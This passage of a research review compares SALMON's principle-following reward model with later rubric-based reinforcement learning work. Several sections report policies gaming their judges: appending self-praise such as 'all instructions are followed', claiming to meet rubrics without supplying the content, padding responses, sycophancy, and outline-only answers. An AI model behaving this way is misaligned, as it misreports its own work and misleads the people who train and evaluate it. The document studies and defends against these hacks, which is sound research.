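Both groups found that scores depend on the principle they supply. *RewardAnything* tested different wordings on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs short correct responses with long, well-formatted wrong ones. A principle that required only accuracy scored 82.5%. One that treated length and accuracy as equally important did much worse, as one would expect. More surprisingly, "good responses should be accurate and detailed" did worse than the nearly empty "good responses are preferred". The best wordings specified which goal matters more when two conflict.

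SALMON's guideline has the weaker form, because it gives its principles no order of importance. If SALMON's reward model reacts as RewardAnything-8B did, stating that accuracy comes before vividness could improve its scores without retraining. *RewardAnything* also reports that replacing GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which it likens to SALMON's approach, lowered the RABench score to 62.3%. This is weak evidence against SALMON's training, because the model in that ablation learned to reproduce written evaluations, while SALMON's learns from preference pairs to output a single score.

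Wang and colleagues tried using a single principle, "accuracy of information", for every question on two benchmarks, instead of a different one for each category. The overall score fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer to difficult questions. So the choice of principle affects the score. But they list "ethical compliance" as the principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. Unless this is a misprint, a principle unrelated to logic gave a better score on reasoning (74.5%) than one about accuracy (69.4%). Changing a principle's wording can apparently change the score without the reward model applying the principle's meaning.

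The Nvidia group also used its reasoning reward model to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. As in SALMON, the policy never saw the principles. But each prompt was paired with a principle that annotators had raised about responses to that prompt, whereas SALMON mostly draws principles at random. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the conventional reward model. SALMON has no such comparison, but this one does not isolate the effect of the principles because the conventional reward model also lacked the written reasoning step.

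### Testing for a reversed verdict

A better test of whether a reward model follows principles would keep the prompt and both responses the same and change only the principle, so that the correct choice reverses. A model that scores only general quality would then be right half the time at best. SALMON's self-praise test comes close, but it covers only one principle and one fixed passage of praise.

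*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of this kind for personalized reward models, which infer a user's tastes from examples of earlier choices. The researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in some of those examples and change nothing else. They keep only the cases where every user whose tastes fit the altered examples would now prefer the opposite response, then count how often the model changes its prediction. The same design could use written principles instead of examples.

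*RMGAP* (2026) takes a related approach, putting different preferences into the prompts to test whether reward models give higher scores to the responses that suit each one. It argues that earlier benchmarks overlook differences in what users want. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines reward models' internal representations and finds that the models often struggle to capture several dimensions of preference. This is a particular concern for SALMON, whose reward model has to apply at least three principles at once. Criteria are now also supplied as input for judging more than single responses. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a judge receives written criteria for an AI agent's long data-analysis task and can revise them.

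SALMON's synthetic pairs could be used to test whether the reward model reverses its preference when the principle changes, because Concise and Comprehensive should favor different responses in many of them. People could check a few hundred such pairs, and the reward model could then score each one twice, once under each principle. Repeating the test with principles from outside the original ten, such as a request for formal language or for no numbered lists, could show how far the model's ability to follow instructions extends.

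## Later training runs that reward written criteria

Since 2025, many researchers have trained language models against written criteria more explicitly than SALMON does. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of criteria called a rubric, and a judge model decides whether the response meets each one. Policies trained this way have developed some of the same reward hacks as SALMON's, including self-praise. The researchers have also measured things that Sun and colleagues did not, such as how far quality falls while the reward still rises and how much a new rule helps.

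### How a rubric becomes a reward

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric with seven criteria for a request about hikes in the Ozarks. For example, the response should recommend five to eight hikes, sort them from shortest to longest, and put each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header. One response meets six of the criteria but fails the header criterion because its headers are only bold.

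Most methods turn these verdicts into the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the hiking response earns 6/7, or about 0.86. He and colleagues use a stricter formula, which gives 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to any other, so the same response earns nothing.

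| | SALMON | Typical rubric-based run |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Three general principles drawn from 14, plus the added principles | Several to a few dozen, written for one prompt |
| Scorer | A reward model trained on preference pairs | A general language model, sometimes fine-tuned as a judge |
| Output | One number for the whole response | A yes or no for each criterion |
| Combination | Learned by the reward model | A stated formula |

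*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) arranges such methods by how much the criteria depend on the prompt. Constitutional AI is at one end, with the same principles for every prompt. SALMON belongs near it, because its principles are general and only the selection drawn from them changes. Criteria written for one prompt can include facts. A rubric for a question about the capital of France can require the answer "Paris", whereas SALMON's Honest and Accurate principle requires accuracy without giving the answer, so it depends on the reward model's knowledge.

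### Rules against self-evaluation

He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long and complicated instructions. In early experiments, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. SALMON's policy had developed nearly the same behavior two years earlier. He and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a response without artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete response that does not break off in its last sentence.

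The SALMON paper says that these criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", but it does not report how often the problem occurred with or without them. Its evidence is a description of the outputs and one pair of responses to a kindergarten teacher who asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10, with about half involving fruit or vegetables. Without the added criteria, the policy follows each joke with a note on the requirements it meets, then revises the set and repeats it. With them, the policy writes five jokes and stops, but all five involve fruit or vegetables, so the response still breaks the instruction that only about half should.

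On the AdvancedIF benchmark, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. That 6.7-point gain came from the whole pipeline, which included a model trained to write rubrics and another trained to judge responses against them. He et al. give no benchmark score for the run without the two added criteria, so it is unknown how much those criteria contributed.

The trained judge probably helped stop the hack. Training raised its agreement with human raters from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. He and colleagues also give an example from a policy trained on the untrained judge's rewards. When a user asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation points, the policy ends its response by counting them and rewriting the invitation over and over. If that run included the two added criteria, as the description of the pipeline suggests, then the judge had the rule but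 failed to enforce it. The policy trained with the better judge writes a clean invitation, but it uses ten exclamation points.

The strict reward should also make an added rule more effective. Breaking any criterion reduces the reward to zero, so a response cannot make up for self-praise by meeting the other criteria. Rewarding the share of criteria met instead lowered the benchmark score from 58.1% to 53.6%.

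Other developers wrote similar rules in 2025. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, learned subjective tasks such as creative writing by comparing pairs of its own outputs. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, the rubrics combined general values such as clarity with fixed rules against opening with praise or justifying the response. Kimi K2's training resembles SALMON more closely than AdvancedIF's does, because the model judged its own responses by general criteria. The developers of Rubicon, a model trained with over 10,000 rubrics, also analyzed reward hacks such as sycophancy and then wrote criteria to guard against them.

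### How much credit the judge gives by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), not used in training, then checked the same responses against the same rubrics. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

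Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

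By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things that the panel unanimously said the response had not done. This share could also rise because a criterion that the judge credits on and off counts as new each time, and these fluctuations make up more of the new credit as real improvement slows. But the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's score had leveled off, and the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end.

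The judges' mistakes fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out. In the rest, the response covered the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. An added rule depends on the same kind of judge, so if the rule has several parts, some of them may not be enforced.

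Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses, and compare the probabilities the policy gives those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score could not be used for this because it peaked at or near the end of every run. SALMON's results also peaked early, and its developers could have tried the same check with their principles in place of a rubric.

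### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge reduces these mistakes but still applies the same rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

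Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carry 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that check whether claims are true or that prohibit something. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. They note that this evidence is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. The stronger judge still roughly halved the loss of overall quality, but it could not penalize faults that the rubric didn't mention.

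SALMON's reinforcement learning principles have a similar imbalance, with none in favor of brevity.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that missing criteria are only part of the problem, because the weighted sum also lets easy points offset a serious failure. In its medical experiments with Qwen3-4B, training raised the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long response.

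The researchers then grouped the existing criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also ends each group with a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. That raised the score on the main decision to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

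They could see part of the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from a paraphrase. SALMON's self-praise test was the same kind of edit. Developers could run a set of such edits on any reward model before using it.

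### Two general rules in every rubric

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, measured most directly what an added rule achieves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions, then added two rules to every rubric. One requires every part of the response to be necessary, and the other requires every claim to be correct. These rules target the padding and errors that Mahmoud and colleagues had found. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the untrained model, without using a rubric.

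| Reward | Win rate, RubricHub medical (%) | Win rate, HealthBench (%) | Average length, RubricHub medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9,195 |
| Rubric with two added rules | 4.3 | 18.5 | 8,457 |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 10.6 | 22.1 | 8,736 |
| Rubric combined with a sentence-by-sentence check | 44.0 | 63.4 | 4,312 |
| Full method | 68.0 | 74.1 | 3,533 |

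The added rules helped a little on RubricHub and more on HealthBench, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the untrained model on most prompts. The trained model's responses were only 8% shorter than with the rubric alone, and about three and a half times as long as the untrained model's.

The fourth row tests the same two qualities in a different way. The judge decides whether each sentence is both necessary and correct, and the share of sentences that pass is the precision. The reward combines this with the weighted share of rubric criteria met, called recall:

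$$R = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Extra material therefore raises the score only if enough of it is useful. The full method also improves how the judge decides which sentences are necessary, by dividing credit among those that address the same criterion.

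The added rules probably did so much less for two reasons. First, they carried little weight. The RubricHub rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed average about 26 criteria, so two more of equal weight would make up roughly 7% of the total. Second, a yes-or-no rule about the whole response stops working once every response breaks it. A response of 9,000 characters almost always contains something unnecessary, so it still breaks the rule after one needless sentence is deleted, and the deletion earns no reward. Judging each sentence separately rewards every such deletion.

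Both rules described the fault clearly, but the policy's outputs mostly still had it, which is some evidence that naming a fault isn't enough to correct it.

### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) vary which of a rubric's criteria count toward the reward, without changing the rubric's wording. At each training step, they remove a random fraction of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

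Removing criteria at random is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose two responses each lead the group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other by gaining one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.6. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a large gain on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have proved that it explains the results.

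They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to separate test questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria removed | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
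| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

The largest late-training gain is 7.0 points on ResearchQA, a test of scientific research questions. All three ResearchQA runs peaked near step 200. Dropout slowed the decline that followed, but the two runs with dropout had still lost more than 16 points by step 600. Stopping at the peak would have been far better than continuing with dropout. However, finding the peak requires a judge other than the one used for training, and the stronger judge here cost 20 times as much.

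The best fraction of criteria to remove varied between models and subjects. In the medical runs with the largest model, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria did at least as well as removing none, while removing 60% did half a point worse. Each result comes from a single run, so a half-point difference is weak evidence.

Removing criteria at random can have less effect when some of them are similar. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, giving each criterion a 50% chance of removal eliminates all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

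SALMON's random draw of three principles from 14 is an early version of the same idea. It leaves out 79% of the principles for each prompt, more than any fraction Yang and colleagues tested. This may not be too many, because SALMON's reward model has learned something about general quality from existing preferences and may use it whichever principles are present. But SALMON's PPO run compares each reward with a value model's prediction rather than with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so the draw can add noise that Yang and colleagues' shared subsets avoid.

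SALMON's design has an advantage for prohibitions because its added principles stay in every guideline and only the ordinary ones change. If dropout removed a rule against self-praise half the time, self-praise could still be rewarded whenever the rule was missing. Rules against known hacks should probably be exempt from dropout.

### Answers that only claim to meet the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues reported an extreme case of self-praise in *OPD Before RL* (October 2026). They compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns to reproduce complete responses written by a stronger model that sees the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own responses, and the stronger model, which also sees the rubric, supplies probabilities for each next token.

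After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science questions, a keyword search looked for responses that mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. It flagged 75.2% of responses from the model prepared by fine-tuning and 1.7% of those from the model prepared by distillation.

One prompt was for a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned model's response includes statements that it presents each step and is at least 7,000 words long, and it ends with a statement that it meets the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score and gave 0.648 to the other model's response, which contains actual formulas.

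Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The fine-tuned model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since only the flagged responses were regraded, they lost about 0.57 points each. The distilled model's average barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but so few of its responses were flagged that this is weak evidence on whether the stricter instruction also penalizes honest answers. The problem looks milder in the paper's main comparison, where GPT-4o-mini had to quote supporting text before crediting content. There, the models prepared by fine-tuning scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same benchmark, depending on their size.

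The habit may have come from the training examples. The stronger model had instructions to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but its responses may still have included claims of compliance. Reinforcement learning would then have made those claims more common because the judge rewarded them. SALMON's self-praise may have a similar origin in the "Good job!" exchanges in its Self-Align prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize the score. The policy then learned another hack, writing outlines of answers that earned credit without the required content.

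The regrading suggests that one sentence can make an existing judge give less credit to unsupported claims, much as SALMON's added principle did. But Wang and colleagues tested that sentence on finished responses. Only a new training run with the stricter judge would show whether the policy starts supplying the content or finds another way to score well.

### Finding the next hack

Sun and colleagues looked for faults by reading outputs, and researchers have begun to automate that search. *CARE* (2026) makes nearly the same case for this as SALMON, comparing rubric revision during training with collecting fresh human feedback, which is slow and expensive. It recommends rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding one when no existing criterion covers the hack. SALMON's three added principles are the second kind of repair, although its length bonus and its principles favoring more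 detail may have encouraged some of the hacks. Rewriting the bonus and those principles might have addressed the cause more directly.

In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads individual training outputs with the current rubric, looks for signs of reward hacking and quotes its evidence. It then decides whether the rubric needs a patch to fix a fault or an upgrade to set a higher standard. Sun and colleagues suggested something similar in a footnote, where they wrote that models could summarize a policy's recurring behavior.

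Updating the criteria automatically does not solve the problem by itself. The method in the third row of Ryu and colleagues' table compares the current policy's responses with the original model's at every step and adds criteria accordingly. It did better than two fixed rules, but the policy it trained won only 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad response that earns full marks under the current rubric, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France would miss the false statement that Paris is in Asia. Rubrics revised over up to seven rounds picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time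 across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained with these rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 tests. SALMON's developers could have tested their reward model in the same way, by searching for poor responses that score well under the principles.

### How far these results apply to SALMON

These studies suggest that a rule against a reward hack works only if the scorer can detect the violation and the penalty exceeds what the policy gains from it. Self-praise is easier to deter than padding because it is easy to detect and adds nothing the user wants, whereas much padding also satisfies other criteria. This is consistent with SALMON, which gives good evidence for its rule against self-praise but none for its rules against general advice and unrequested teaching.

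The results do not transfer directly to SALMON, because its reward model produces a learned score rather than a sum of verdicts. Nobody sets how much an added principle changes that score, and the change can be large. In the self-praise test, the penalty exceeded the typical difference between two responses, whereas two rules among 26 criteria have no such effect. A learned score can also fall gradually as a response becomes more padded, while a yes-or-no rule treats slightly and very padded responses the same.

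An incomplete list of principles may also do less harm in SALMON than an incomplete rubric would. A rubric gives no penalty for a fault it does not mention, but SALMON's reward model first learned from 320,000 existing preferences, so it may give a misleading or tedious response a lower score even when no principle covers the fault. This protection depends on the quality of those preferences, and the reward model's other weaknesses, including its tendency to favor praise, also come from training.

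Rubrics make errors much easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify 53,447 criteria that a judge had credited and the panel had unanimously rejected, and sort them by type. SALMON produces a single number, so to learn which principle raised or lowered it, its developers would have to rescore the same response under different guidelines, as they did for self-praise.
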